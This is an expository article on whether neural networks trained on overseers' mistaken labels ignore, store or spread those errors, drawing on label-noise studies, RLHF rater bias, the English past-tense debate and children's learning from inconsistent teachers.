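# Can a model learn the intended rule while memorizing its overseers' mistakes?

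## The question, and how to tell a stored mistake from a spread one

Most machine-learning models are trained on inputs paired with answers, or with verdicts on answers, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match. This feedback comes from an *overseer*, which may be a person, a weaker model or an automatic grader. The goal is for the model to learn an *intended rule*, a mapping from situations to right answers, but overseers make mistakes, so their feedback reflects the rule imperfectly. The question is whether the model can learn the rule anyway, and what happens to the mistakes.

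Suppose an overseer writes out answers to 100 addition problems and gets 5 wrong. One wrong answer is 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. A model trained on this list is then given the same problem again, along with sums that weren't on the list. If it answers 5485 and adds correctly elsewhere, the mistake is an *ignored error*. If it answers 7143 but still adds correctly elsewhere, the mistake is a *stored error*, which the model keeps as an isolated exception. If it gets new sums wrong in the way the overseer did, the mistake is a *spread error*. Stored errors do little harm because they affect only questions from the training set, whereas a spread error affects every new question of its kind.

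The false sum comes from an experiment in *Reason to Rote*, in which Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. Deliberately planted mistakes like these are called *label noise*. The broader term *exception* covers any training item whose given answer departs from the rule, whether or not the departure is justified.

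### The networks and how people train them

All the models discussed here are neural networks, which compute an output from an input using many adjustable weights. A plain feed-forward network passes the signal through a series of layers in one direction. A recurrent network processes a sequence piece by piece and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Convolutional networks, mostly used for images, apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, so the weights that detect an edge in one corner can detect one anywhere else. Today's large language models are transformers, which take in a stretch of text all at once and compute, for each position, how much to draw from the other positions.

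Pretraining is a long first round of training on general data, in which a language model usually learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller, chosen dataset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes how developers use both to train a model on human preferences. They first fine-tune a pretrained model on selected examples. They then train a second network, the *reward model*, on raters' choices between pairs of outputs. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Mistakes can enter through the examples or the raters' choices.

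Regularization, which means any addition to training that keeps a network from fitting every detail of its data, can determine whether the network stores errors or ignores them. For instance, weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero, and dropout switches off random units during training. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained feed-forward networks on clock arithmetic (addition that wraps round at a fixed number) after replacing 35% of the training answers at random. Without regularization, the network reproduced the corrupted answers and still solved nearly all new problems. With enough weight decay, it gave the true answers even to problems whose training answers had been corrupted.

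### Four scores

An experimenter has to know the true answers to sort errors this way, which is why much of the evidence comes from mistakes that experimenters planted deliberately. They mainly use three scores. The first is accuracy on new items, measured against the true answers. The other two are how often the model repeats the wrong label on mislabelled training items and how often it gives the true answer on those items.

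When there are only two possible answers, such as approve and reject, one of these last two is enough, because a model that does not repeat the mistake must have corrected it. With more possible answers, both are needed, because the model can give an answer that is neither the truth nor the overseer's version. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) therefore splits mislabelled images into those the network got right, those where it repeated the wrong label, and the rest.

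The scores also depend on when in training they are measured. Du and colleagues scored the leading digit of each answer throughout training. By step 4,000 the model was right on nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had only been trained on wrong answers to them. After about step 5,000 it began to get fewer of them right and to match the wrong labels more often. By the end it reproduced the wrong labels almost perfectly and still got new sums right. An experimenter who stopped at step 4,000 would have reported that the model ignored the errors, even though it went on to store them.

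Near-perfect accuracy on the training labels, including the wrong ones, shows that a model has not ignored the errors, but not whether it stored or spread them. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) reports on a convolutional network that learned to sort small photographs into ten classes, with varying shares of the labels flipped at random. At every noise level the network matched its training labels almost perfectly, but it was less accurate on clean new images when more of those labels were wrong.

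Average accuracy on new items can mislead too. Suppose that only five of the 100 sums require carrying a digit, and that the overseer forgot to carry in all five. A model that learns not to carry still gets about 95 of every 100 new sums right, which looks like a small loss of quality. A fourth score reveals the problem by measuring accuracy on new items that resemble the mislabelled ones, in this case new sums that require carrying. The figures below are invented and are for models trained on a larger set with the same make-up.

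| Outcome | All new sums: right | Mislabelled sums: wrong label repeated | Mislabelled sums: true answer given | New sums with a carry: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored error | 99% | 1% | 98% | 97% |
| Stored error | 99% | 98% | 1% | 96% |
| Spread error | 94% | 98% | 1% | 2% |

Stored and spread errors look identical on the mislabelled sums and differ by only five points on new sums overall, but the last column distinguishes them. Sums with a carry are harder anyway, so an otherwise identical model trained on correct answers should take the same test as a control. In this example, no correct entry in the training set shows how to carry, so a model could produce the results in the upper two rows only if it had learned carrying elsewhere, for instance in pretraining.

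Another way to separate storage from spreading is to take the item out and train again. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define the memorization of a training item (x, y) as

P(the model answers y to x, after training with the item) − P(the model answers y to x, after training without it).

If the model stored 7143, it is unlikely to produce that answer when trained without that entry, so the difference is close to 1. If it learned to drop carries, it will still drop them on the deleted sum, so the difference is close to 0. The method takes a lot of compute, and Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data to estimate their values.

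Their results also cast some doubt on the idea that a memorized example stays an isolated exception. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorized training image raised the network's accuracy on a particular test image by an estimated 15 percentage points or more. The two images in most pairs looked alike. Feldman and Zhang were searching for helpful influence, so these pairs are not examples of mistakes spreading. But they show that a memorized image can change a network's answers on very similar images, and a wrong label could presumably do the same.

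All of these scores measure a network's answers, which can differ from what it has learned internally. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on clock arithmetic with 80% of the training labels wrong. This badly hurt the networks' accuracy on new problems, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each unit's weights, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The networks had learned the rule, but the weights that fitted the wrong labels had kept it from showing in their answers.

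### Random and patterned errors

A *random error* is a mistake that can't be predicted from the input, such as a typo. A *patterned error*, such as the forgotten carry, recurs whenever the input has a particular feature, so a model can learn it as a separate rule.

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of label noise. Noise is symmetric if a true label is equally likely to be replaced by any of the others, and asymmetric if one wrong label is more likely than the rest. It is instance-dependent if the chance of a mistake also varies with the item's features. Symmetric noise is random in the sense used here, and the other two kinds are patterned. Asymmetric noise counts as patterned because a model can usually infer the true class from the input. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) treats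 instance-dependent noise as the more realistic model of annotators' mistakes.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that more labels will average out raters' lapses if those lapses are independent and centred on a stable judgement, but that no amount of averaging will remove a bias in one direction. They report no experiment, but Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) provide relevant data in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid online workers to label 50,000 small photographs, with three workers per photograph. Single labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced this to 9%. If the workers had erred independently, and evenly across the nine wrong classes, the vote would have reduced it to about 6%, so some of the mistakes were shared. For example, workers mistook trucks for automobiles, or the reverse, in 25–30% of cases.

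Patterned errors also seem to do more harm than other errors at the same rate. Wei and colleagues made an artificial version of their workers' mistakes that confused the same classes at the same rates, but without depending on the individual picture. Networks with ordinary training scored 4 to 9 points lower when trained on the human labels than on the artificial ones. Most methods designed for noisy labels also did worse with the human labels, though a few did equally well or slightly better.

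Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, found something similar in text. They fine-tuned a transformer that picks one of several options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Replacing 20% of the training labels at random lowered accuracy on clean test items by 3.4 points. Replacing 20% with a fixed wrong option for each right one, chosen because earlier models most readily confused the two, lowered it by 7.4 points. Khan and Misri note that the corrupted rows in the second case "agree with each other". They ran each condition once, and they used the test items to help choose the wrong options, which may exaggerate the gap.

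Why should an equal number of mistakes do unequal damage? Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact answer for a simple class of learners. Suppose that a student model can express only some functions, and that it fits its supervisor's labels as closely as those functions allow. Then its expected squared error is

R = A + ‖Pe‖²

where *e* is the supervisor's error, *Pe* is the part of that error the student can express, and *A* is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. Whatever the student cannot express drops out. In one of their examples two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, yet the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The theorem covers linear learners only, and fine-tuned language models are not linear. As an intuition it fits the sums quite well: "forget to carry" is a short rule that a network can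 express with ease, while five unrelated typing slips have no short rule behind them.

People disagree about how much of this carries over to human values. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky says that human raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable".

### Why irregular verbs, and where the comparison fails

Long before anyone fine-tuned a language model, psychologists studied learners who had to pick up a rule and its exceptions from the same examples. *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (Seidenberg and Plaut, 2014) explains why the English past tense was a good test. It is systematic, since most verbs take *-ed*, and productive, since people who meet the invented verb *wug* will readily say *wugged*. It also has exceptions that depart from the pattern to different degrees, from *keep–kept* to *go–went*.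 A learner has to store *went* and still get *wugged* right, which is the combination of scores in the stored-error row of the table.

The verbs also offer a parallel for the fourth score. *Hit* and *cut* do not change in the past tense. Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), cite a suggestion that young children wrongly extend this pattern to other verbs, and they found the same tendency in their network. The network was more likely to leave a verb unchanged by mistake if the verb ended in *t* or *d*, so the pattern had spread from the exceptions to similar verbs.

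The comparison fails because irregular verbs are correct exceptions to a rule, while an overseer's slips are errors. A child who says *goed* instead of *went* is overregularizing, or applying the rule to an exception, and adults count this as a mistake. A model that answers 5485 where its overseer wrote 7143 is also applying the rule to an exception, but here that is the desired result. The ideal learner would store the irregular verbs and ignore the overseer's slips, but it isn't told which exceptions are correct. Feldman and Zhang argue that the data alone may not show this, because a rare but correct example can be statistically indistinguishable from a mislabelled one. On their account, a learner that avoids memorizing the mislabelled examples will lose some correct ones too.

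Repetition helps a child somewhat here, because eight of the ten most frequent verbs in Rumelhart and McClelland's list are irregular, and the child hears those forms over and over. A typing slip in a training set may occur only once, so a learner could reasonably trust the exceptions that recur. This does not protect the learner against patterned errors, which also recur.

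## Irregular verbs in children and in the network of 1986

English-speaking children's accuracy on irregular verbs tends to fall and then recover, a pattern psychologists call U-shaped development. Rumelhart and McClelland summarize earlier studies in three stages. At first a child uses few past tenses, mostly very common irregular ones such as *came*, *got* and *went*, and usually gets them right. Later the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, can add *-ed* to an invented verb, and starts to say *comed* or *goed*. Finally the child uses the correct irregular forms again, while still adding *-ed* to new verbs. The stages overlap a good deal. A child in the second stage may say *went*, *goed* and *wented* in a single conversation, and the recovery takes several years.

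### How often children overregularize

In *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), Marcus, Pinker and colleagues measured the size of the dip. They collected 11,521 irregular past tenses from the everyday speech of 83 children. For each child, they divided the number of overregularized forms by the total number of irregular past tenses, correct and overregularized, leaving out bare verbs, as in *yesterday I go*. The median rate was 2.5%. They also found that the rate stayed roughly constant over time and did not depend on the share of regular verbs in the parents' or the children's speech.

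A low average can hide many errors on particular verbs, because a few very common verbs supply most of the past tenses in any recording. Suppose a child produces 950 past tenses of familiar irregular verbs, all correct, and 50 of rarer ones, half of them wrong. The overall error rate is 2.5%, but the rate on the rarer verbs is 50%. Maratsos (2000), in *More Overregularizations After All*, argued that most children's overall rates would be low even if *goed* were a real alternative to *went* in their grammar. In long-running records of three children, Maratsos found substantial periods of overregularization, with much higher rates in one child, a boy called Abe.

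Denser recordings catch enough uses of the rarer verbs to count each verb separately. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004) used such a record in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* and found higher rates of overregularization for some verbs. They also point to evidence that children can keep making these errors for long periods while hearing plenty of correct forms.

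### The two-route theory

The rate matters because Marcus and colleagues had used it to support a particular theory of how people form past tenses. Steven Pinker, Alan Prince, Michael Ullman and others developed the theory, which Pinker, in *Words and Rules*, bases on two separate mechanisms, an associative memory for words and a system of rules that manipulate symbols. A speaker who needs a past tense goes through these steps:

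1. Search memory for a stored past tense of the verb.
2. If there is one, say it and block the rule, so that *went* keeps *goed* from coming out.
3. If there is none, add *-ed* to the verb.

Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, write the rule as Past(*x*) = *x* + *ed* and the exception as Past(*go*) = *went*. When both apply, the more specific one takes precedence. The variable *x* stands for any verb, however it sounds and however rarely the speaker has heard it.

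On this theory, a child who says *goed* may know *went* but fail to retrieve it in time. Errors should therefore be rare and mostly affect irregular forms that the child has seldom heard. As Ramscar and Yarlett describe the account, errors should also fade as repeated exposure strengthens the memory of the correct form. A child who keeps saying *goed* for months while hearing *went* every day is harder to explain, which is why both Maratsos and Maslen et al. looked for such cases.

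The theory also predicts that the two routes will interfere with each other unequally. The rule can be applied to an irregular verb whenever memory fails, but a stored exception can affect only other stored words, not the rule. McClelland and Patterson (2002), in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, explain that Pinker gives memory associative properties like those of a neural network, to account for people who occasionally say *brang* for *brought* or offer *splung* as the past tense of an invented verb, *spling*.

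### One set of weights for the rule and its exceptions

Rumelhart and McClelland built a network with no word list and no rule. It has a single layer of weights, which connect every input unit directly to every output unit. They explain the principle with a toy version that has eight input units and eight output units. Every input switches on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6, and either 7 or 8. The rule is to copy the first two and swap the last, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8 and 3-5-8 becomes 3-5-7. All 18 possible inputs follow the rule except 1-4-7, which stays the same.

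Each output unit adds up the weights from the input units that are on. It then switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − θ)/T))

where *s* is the sum, *θ* is the unit's threshold, and *T*, the temperature, sets how random the unit is. With a threshold of zero, a positive sum makes the unit more likely to be on than off.

Output unit 7 shows how the rule and the exception can coexist. The weights below are invented and are simpler than those the network learned. Input 8 has a weight of +4 and input 7 has a weight of −4, which together produce the swap. Inputs 1 and 4 each have a weight of +3, and the other inputs have a weight of zero.

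| Input | Sum at output unit 7 | Unit 7 should be | Chance of a mistake (θ = 0, T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (the exception) | 3 + 3 − 4 = +2 | on | 12% |
| 1-5-7 | 3 − 4 = −1 | off | 27% |
| 2-4-7 | 3 − 4 = −1 | off | 27% |
| 2-5-7 | −4 | off | 2% |
| 2-5-8 | +4 | on | 2% |

Every sum has the right sign, so the same eight weights hold both the rule and the exception. However, 1-5-7 and 2-4-7 each have one more unit in common with the exception than 2-5-7 does, and the network is much more likely to get them wrong than 2-5-7. Larger weights would make all these mistakes rarer. Rumelhart and McClelland note that their network had to adjust several other connections to keep the exception from causing errors on inputs like 1-5-7 and 2-4-7.

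Training changes a weight only after a mistake. If an output unit is off and should be on, the procedure raises the weights from all the active input units by a fixed step. If the unit is on and should be off, the procedure lowers them by the same step. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the toy network on only the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each, after which each output unit was right close to 90% of the time. Then they trained it on all 18 patterns. After ten rounds the network applied the regular pattern to the exception too, because 17 of every 18 examples pushed the weights towards the swap. After 40 rounds it still got the last two units of the exception wrong more than half the time. It began to accommodate the exception only when it was making very few mistakes on the regular patterns, and after 500 rounds it got nearly everything right.

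Du and colleagues trained a language model on sums, some of which were false, and it also learned the rule before the exceptions, which in its case were mistakes. The toy network would have gone through the same steps if the correct answer for 1-4-7 had been 1-4-8 and an overseer had written 1-4-7 by mistake.

### The full network

The full network has 460 input units and 460 output units, and therefore 211,600 weights. The units have no order, but the sounds of a word do, so Rumelhart and McClelland coded each sound together with its neighbours. *Came* becomes three overlapping triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. A separate unit for every possible triple would have taken more than 40,000 units, and similar-sounding words would often have shared none, so they replaced the sounds with phonetic features. For instance, one unit switches on whenever a vowel stands between two consonants that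 stop the flow of air through the mouth, as in *came*. Each triple switches on 16 such units. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on most of the closely related units, so that what the network learned about one verb would carry over more readily to similar verbs.

They first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, going through the list ten times. Then they added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and went through all 420 another 190 times. To find the network's strongest response, they scored several candidate past tenses by how well each accounted for the output units that were on. For *give*, the candidates were *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved*.

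During the first ten rounds the network learned the common irregular verbs fairly well. When training on the new verbs began, its scores on those irregular verbs dropped, and for about 20 rounds *gived* and *gaved* together scored higher than *gave*. The scores for the correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Its scores on the regular verbs among the first ten did not drop in this way.

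Rumelhart and McClelland then froze the weights and tested the network on 86 verbs it had never received. It set more than 90% of the output features correctly, and almost 85% on the irregular verbs. When it produced whole words, most of the new irregular verbs came out regular, as *catched* and *digged*. But it had also learned the smaller patterns among the irregular verbs and extended them to new ones. It correctly left *bid* as *bid*, and it produced *wept* alongside *weeped* and *clung* alongside *clinged*.

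The same tendency produced errors on regular verbs. The network gave *slept* for *slip*, and both *sept* and *sipped* for *sip*. Rumelhart and McClelland suggest that *sept* followed the pattern of *sleep–slept*, *keep–kept* and *sweep–swept*. All three pairs are correct English, so accurate training data led to mistakes on similar new words.

### Pinker and Prince's objections

The dip was Rumelhart and McClelland's main evidence that the network learned as children do. Pinker and Prince attributed it to the training schedule. The dip began exactly when the 410 verbs were added, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Rumelhart and McClelland had defended the jump on the grounds that a child's vocabulary grows explosively at some point, and that children can learn past tenses only for verbs whose present tense they already know. Pinker and Prince checked records of children's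 speech and found that about half of the children's verbs were regular at every stage, including when the errors began. While one child, Eve, was overregularizing, the adults around her used irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones.

The children's data are strong evidence against this explanation of the dip. Pinker and Prince point out that a network that responds only to the mixture of its examples could produce almost any curve if the mixture changed in the right way. They also wonder whether 190 rounds on the first ten verbs, instead of ten, would have fixed the irregular forms so firmly that the network never overregularized them. But the objection does not affect the toy demonstration, which shows only that one set of weights can hold a rule and an exception, and that the exception can return after the rule has overridden it.

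Pinker and Prince also objected to the network's handling of new regular verbs. For 48 of the 72 tested, it gave only the correct past tense. They count the other 24, a third of the test, as failures. That is harsh, since for 12 of them the correct form also passed Rumelhart and McClelland's cut-off, along with at least one wrong form. Six had only wrong forms above the cut-off, and six, including *jump* and *warm*, had no form above it. Some of the wrong forms were unlike anything an adult would say, such as *membled* for *mail* and *toureder* for *tour*. Rumelhart and McClelland agreed that people were unlikely to make such errors, and suggested that extra connections among the output units could filter them out.

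Pinker and Prince traced the failures to the network's lack of a variable standing for any verb. It learned only about particular sounds, so it might give a poor answer or none for a verb made of unfamiliar sound combinations, whereas a person can add *-ed* to any verb. It also could not separate *ring–rang* from *wring–wrung*, because the two verbs sound alike and sound was its only input.

Marcus (2001), in *Relations between Variables*, gives a simpler example. A learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then say what goes with 1111. People answer 1111, but some networks answer 1110. All the training examples end in 0, so in a network like Rumelhart and McClelland's, training would never have raised the weights into the last output unit. In his analysis, many networks can represent the rule "copy the input", but nothing guarantees that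 training will lead them to it. This matters for faulty feedback too, because a network that has learned the rule only for familiar-looking cases cannot use it to correct an overseer's mistake in an unfamiliar case.

### Exceptions that are partly regular

Seidenberg and Plaut defend the network but describe it as an early effort, idiosyncratic compared with the many models that followed. Like McClelland and Patterson, they argue that the two-route theory draws too sharp a line between regular and irregular verbs. *Slept* is irregular only in its vowel, since it ends in the *t* sound that the regular rule would add to *sleep*. *Kept*, *felt* and *told* also combine a changed vowel with a regular-looking ending, while *went* has almost nothing in common with *go*.

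In the two-route theory, *slept* is stored as a word and produced without the rule. In a single network, the weights that produce the ending of *stepped* also help to produce the ending of *slept*, so the network has to learn only the vowel separately. If so, verbs that depart less from the rule should be easier to learn. Rumelhart and McClelland compared their results with an analysis of preschoolers' speech by the linguists Joan Bybee and Dan Slobin. The children and the network both overregularized verbs like *blow–blew* the most, and verbs like *feel–felt* and *catch–caught* little. Rumelhart and McClelland attribute the difference to how far each group departs from the general pattern. However, Bybee and Slobin had proposed that a final *t* or *d* helps children recognize a form as a past tense, and Pinker and Prince argue that a rule-based learner could account for the same ordering.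 The comparison therefore does little to decide between the theories.

McClelland and Patterson had more direct evidence against a separate rule. Children who acquire a rule might be expected to start using it suddenly. Marcus and colleagues reported that one child, Adam, went from adding *-ed* to none of his regular past tenses to adding it to all of them within three months. McClelland and Patterson replied that the 100% figure rested on eight observations. They cited a reanalysis in which James Hoeffner found that Adam and two other children took about a year to go from seldom adding the ending to adding it fairly reliably.

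They also cite experiments suggesting that similar verbs influence regular past tenses. English has more than 300 verbs that end in a sound like the last one in *rush* or *laugh*, and all of them are regular. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people rate an invented verb's regular past tense more highly when the verb belongs to a reliable group like this. Michael Ramscar found that meaning also has an effect. He gave people the invented verb *frink* in different contexts, and they usually said *frank* when it seemed to mean something like *drink*, but said *frinked* more often when its meaning seemed closer to *blink*. A rule that applies to any verb regardless of its sound and meaning would not by itself produce these differences.

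Pinker and Prince pointed out that *knelt* first appears in the nineteenth century, although *kneel* rhymes with many regular verbs, such as *heal*, *peel* and *seal*. If regular verbs drew similar-sounding verbs into their pattern, *kneel* should have stayed regular. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut say it is not clear who won the debate.

### What each theory implies about wrong forms

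Rumelhart and McClelland gave their network only correct past tenses, and neither side was writing about teachers who make mistakes. Both sides' theories still have consequences for such cases, as when a parent says *jamp* instead of *jumped*.

According to the two-route theory, a child who hears *jamp* from a parent often enough will store it just like *went*. The stored form then blocks *jumped*, so the child repeats this stored error but still adds *-ed* to other verbs. If the child hears *jamp* only once, the memory may be too weak to retrieve, in which case the rule supplies *jumped* and the error is ignored. Separate storage protects the rule in both cases, but only partly, because the memory is associative. A parent who also said *pamp* and *bamp* might lead the child to say *damp* for *dumped*, by the same process that produces *brang*. A verb that resembles none of the stored forms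 would still get *-ed*.

This protection works only if the child has already found the right rule. Pinker and Prince sketch a learner that forms candidate rules from the past tenses it hears and strengthens a candidate each time another verb fits it. It would also strengthen candidates that came from the parent's mistakes. If the parent left *-ed* off most verbs, the child could end up with "leave the verb unchanged" as the rule. A later proposal called the Tolerance Principle tries to predict, with a formula, how many exceptions a rule can survive.

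In a network with shared weights, learning *jamp* changes connections that *pump* and *bump* also use. In the toy network, the exception 1-4-7 made mistakes much more likely on inputs that shared one of its first two units, but did not affect 2-5-7. Correct examples of similar verbs push the weights back, so after enough training the network may store a single *jamp* among many correct neighbours as an isolated error. With few correct neighbours, or several mistakes of the same kind, the wrong vowel is more likely to spread to new verbs that sound similar. Today's language models also learn rules and exceptions in shared weights, so how far a mistake spreads in them should depend on how many correct examples resemble the mislabelled one.

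## Children whose teachers make mistakes, and how many exceptions a rule survives

The best-documented case of a child learning from faulty teachers is that of a deaf boy whom researchers call Simon. His deaf parents both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15, and he had no other source of it. People who learn a language that late often keep using its grammar inconsistently, sometimes producing the right form and sometimes a wrong one or none. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, tested Simon at age 7 and compared him with his parents and with eight children of native signers.

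The test covered verbs of motion, which combine several meaningful parts in a single sign. The movement and location of the hands show how and where something moves, and the handshape shows what kind of thing is moving. Simon's parents got the movement and location parts right about 65–75% of the time. Simon scored about 20 points higher, roughly as high as the children of native signers. If he had copied his parents' forms in the proportions he saw, he would have done no better than they did.

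He did less well on handshapes. Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014) examine these scores in detail in a mathematical paper also titled *When Learners Surpass Their Models*. For the main object in a scene, Simon was no more accurate than his parents overall. For a secondary object, he was right 59% of the time, against their 43% and 37%. His sign for vehicles helps explain his lower scores on handshapes. His father signed vehicles with a handshape that is incorrect in ASL 67% of the time, his mother used it 47% of the time, and Simon used it 73% of the time. Singleton and Newport took this as evidence that he was learning from his parents and not from a fluent signer. He mostly ignored his parents' scattered slips, which were close to random errors, but the vehicle handshape was a patterned error, and he made it more consistently than they did.

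The sign for planes complicates this a little. Simon's parents got it right only 44% and 11% of the time, yet he got it right 67% of the time. Mandelshtam and Komarova suggest that a learner can do better than his teachers when their wrong forms vary, because the correct form may still be more common than any one of them. They also consider that Simon may simply have been slower with complicated handshapes, some of which combine separate parts for size and shape. A child who gets each of three parts right 85% of the time will get the whole handshape right only about 61% of the time.

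Simon is one child, but there are similar cases. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) mentions three other deaf children who made their parents' ASL more regular. It also describes immigrants' children in Stockholm who learned Swedish mainly from adults who spoke it inconsistently. The children spoke more consistently than the adults, but their Swedish still differed from that of native speakers.

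### Invented languages with inconsistent grammar

Researchers could not control what Simon's parents signed, so in 2005 Hudson Kam and Newport taught people an invented language with one inconsistent feature. A determiner, a small word like *the*, appeared with nouns only some of the time, and nothing in the sentence predicted when. Adults used the determiner about as often as they had heard it, which psychologists call probability matching. Children used it more systematically than they had heard it used.

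Besides leaving forms out, Simon's parents had replaced them with various wrong ones, so in 2009 Hudson Kam and Newport imitated that. Sixty adults spent eight sessions watching short videos and hearing sentences that described them. In every group, a noun had its main determiner 60% of the time. In one group, the other 40% had no determiner. In the remaining groups, 2, 4, 8 or 16 different "noise" determiners shared the 40% equally and occurred at random. When the adults then described new scenes, those who had heard 2 noise determiners used the main determiner only slightly more than 60% of the time, while those who had heard 16 used it almost 90% of the time.

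Adults can learn a word that makes up only 2.5% of the examples if another word predicts it. Hudson Kam and Newport gave 11 more adults a language with determiners that rare, but each rare determiner always went with the same noun, just as *went* always goes with *go*. These adults learned most of the rare forms. When they made mistakes, they were no more likely to use the common determiners than to give other wrong answers. Rarity alone therefore doesn't explain why adults largely dropped the rare forms when nothing predicted them.

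The third experiment compared children of about 5 to 7 with adults, using a simpler language. On average, children and adults used the main determiner about equally often, but a much larger share of the children followed a consistent pattern. Hudson Kam and Newport called a speaker systematic if all of their answers, or all but one, followed a single pattern. Of those who had heard an inconsistent language, 19 of 22 children were systematic, compared with 2 of 12 adults.

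Not all the children settled on the right pattern, though. Eight always used the main determiner, and eight never used any. One always used the same noise determiner. Two made up rules, such as using determiners with objects but never with subjects. The training may have encouraged some children to leave determiners out, because the experimenter taught the nouns without them. Children followed the majority more closely in a later experiment that Newport (2016) describes in *Statistical language learning*. They heard one determiner 67% of the time and another 33%, and used the common one about 90% of the time. Adults used the two almost exactly as often as they had heard them.

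Hudson Kam and Newport suggest that children regularize because they have more trouble than adults storing or retrieving forms that are rare and unpredictable. This would also explain why adults started to regularize when they had to track 16 noise forms. The children's sentence ratings suggest that retrieval is at least part of the trouble, since they seemed to recognize noise determiners that they did not produce.

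### When the majority is wrong

A learner who uses each form as often as the teacher does will make mistakes as often as the teacher, while one who always picks the most common form will make fewer when that form is correct. If a teacher is right 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over 16 wrong forms, each wrong form is much rarer than the correct one, so the second learner can avoid mistakes entirely.

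Mandelshtam and Komarova give a simple model of a learner who favours the majority without knowing which form is correct. The learner keeps a counter that runs from 0 to *L*. Each time the teacher uses form 1, the counter goes up by one, unless it is already at *L*. Each time the teacher uses form 2, it goes down by one, unless it is already at 0. The learner uses form 1 with a probability equal to the counter divided by *L*. If the teacher uses form 1 a share *ν* of the time, the learner's average share in the long run is

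P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1)/(λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1/(λ − 1)], where λ = ν/(1 − ν)

They prove that P is greater than *ν* whenever *ν* is more than one half, and that it approaches 100% as *L* grows. With *L* = 10, a form that the teacher uses 70% of the time rises to about 93% in the learner, which is similar to what happened with the movement and location parts of Simon's signs. Simon's parents used the wrong vehicle handshape 57% of the time on average. A form used that often rises to about 74%, and Simon's figure was 73%. A correct form that the teacher uses only 43% of the time would fall to about 26%.

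The counter therefore removes scattered errors and strengthens a consistent one by the same process. More examples from the same teacher would not help, since the consistent error would still be in the majority. Image classifiers trained on some wrong labels also depend on the correct label being the most common one.

Whether a learner drops a teacher's mistake depends largely on which examples the learner counts together. A teacher can use the wrong handshape for most vehicles, and that handshape can still be rare in signing as a whole. A learner who counted all objects together would drop it, but would also drop the correct handshapes for other uncommon objects. The adults who stored a separate determiner for each noun show the opposite tendency. They would keep the irregular *went*, but also any mistake that a teacher always made on the same word.

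### The Tolerance Principle

Learners who store exceptions still have to decide whether the remaining examples justify a rule. Charles Yang, a linguist, proposed a formula for this in 2016 and called it the Tolerance Principle. If a rule could apply to *N* items, and *e* of them are exceptions, learners will apply the rule to new items if and only if

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. Linguists call such a rule productive. The formula counts different words, not how often each one occurs, so *went* is one exception however many times a child hears it.

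| Items the rule could apply to | Most exceptions allowed | Share of the items |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4.1 | 46% |
| 100 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 145 | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | about 72,400 | 7% |

The share of exceptions a rule can survive shrinks as the list of words grows. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, see this as an advantage, because children find the rules of their language while they know only a few hundred words. Their sample of English spoken to children contains 1,494 past-tense verbs, of which 120 are irregular. A list that long allows about 204 exceptions, so the *-ed* rule is well within the limit.

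The formula comes from a comparison of search times. Alves (2022), in *Deriving Dynamical Systems for Language Based on the Tolerance Principle*, sets out the steps:

1. A speaker without a rule keeps all *N* words in one list, with the most frequent first, and searches it from the top.
2. A speaker with a rule lists only the *e* exceptions and, as in the two-route theory, checks them before applying the rule. Every regular word therefore costs *e* steps.
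3. Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second word on the list is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. An average search through a list of *n* words then takes n/H_n steps, where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.
4. The learner adopts the rule if it makes the average search shorter:

(e/N) × (e/H_e) + (1 − e/N) × e < N/H_N

5. When *N* is large, H_N is close to ln N, and the highest *e* that satisfies the inequality is close to N/ln N.

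For 100 words, the search takes an average of 19.3 steps without a rule, 9.3 with a rule that has 10 exceptions, and 23.3 with a rule that has 30 exceptions.

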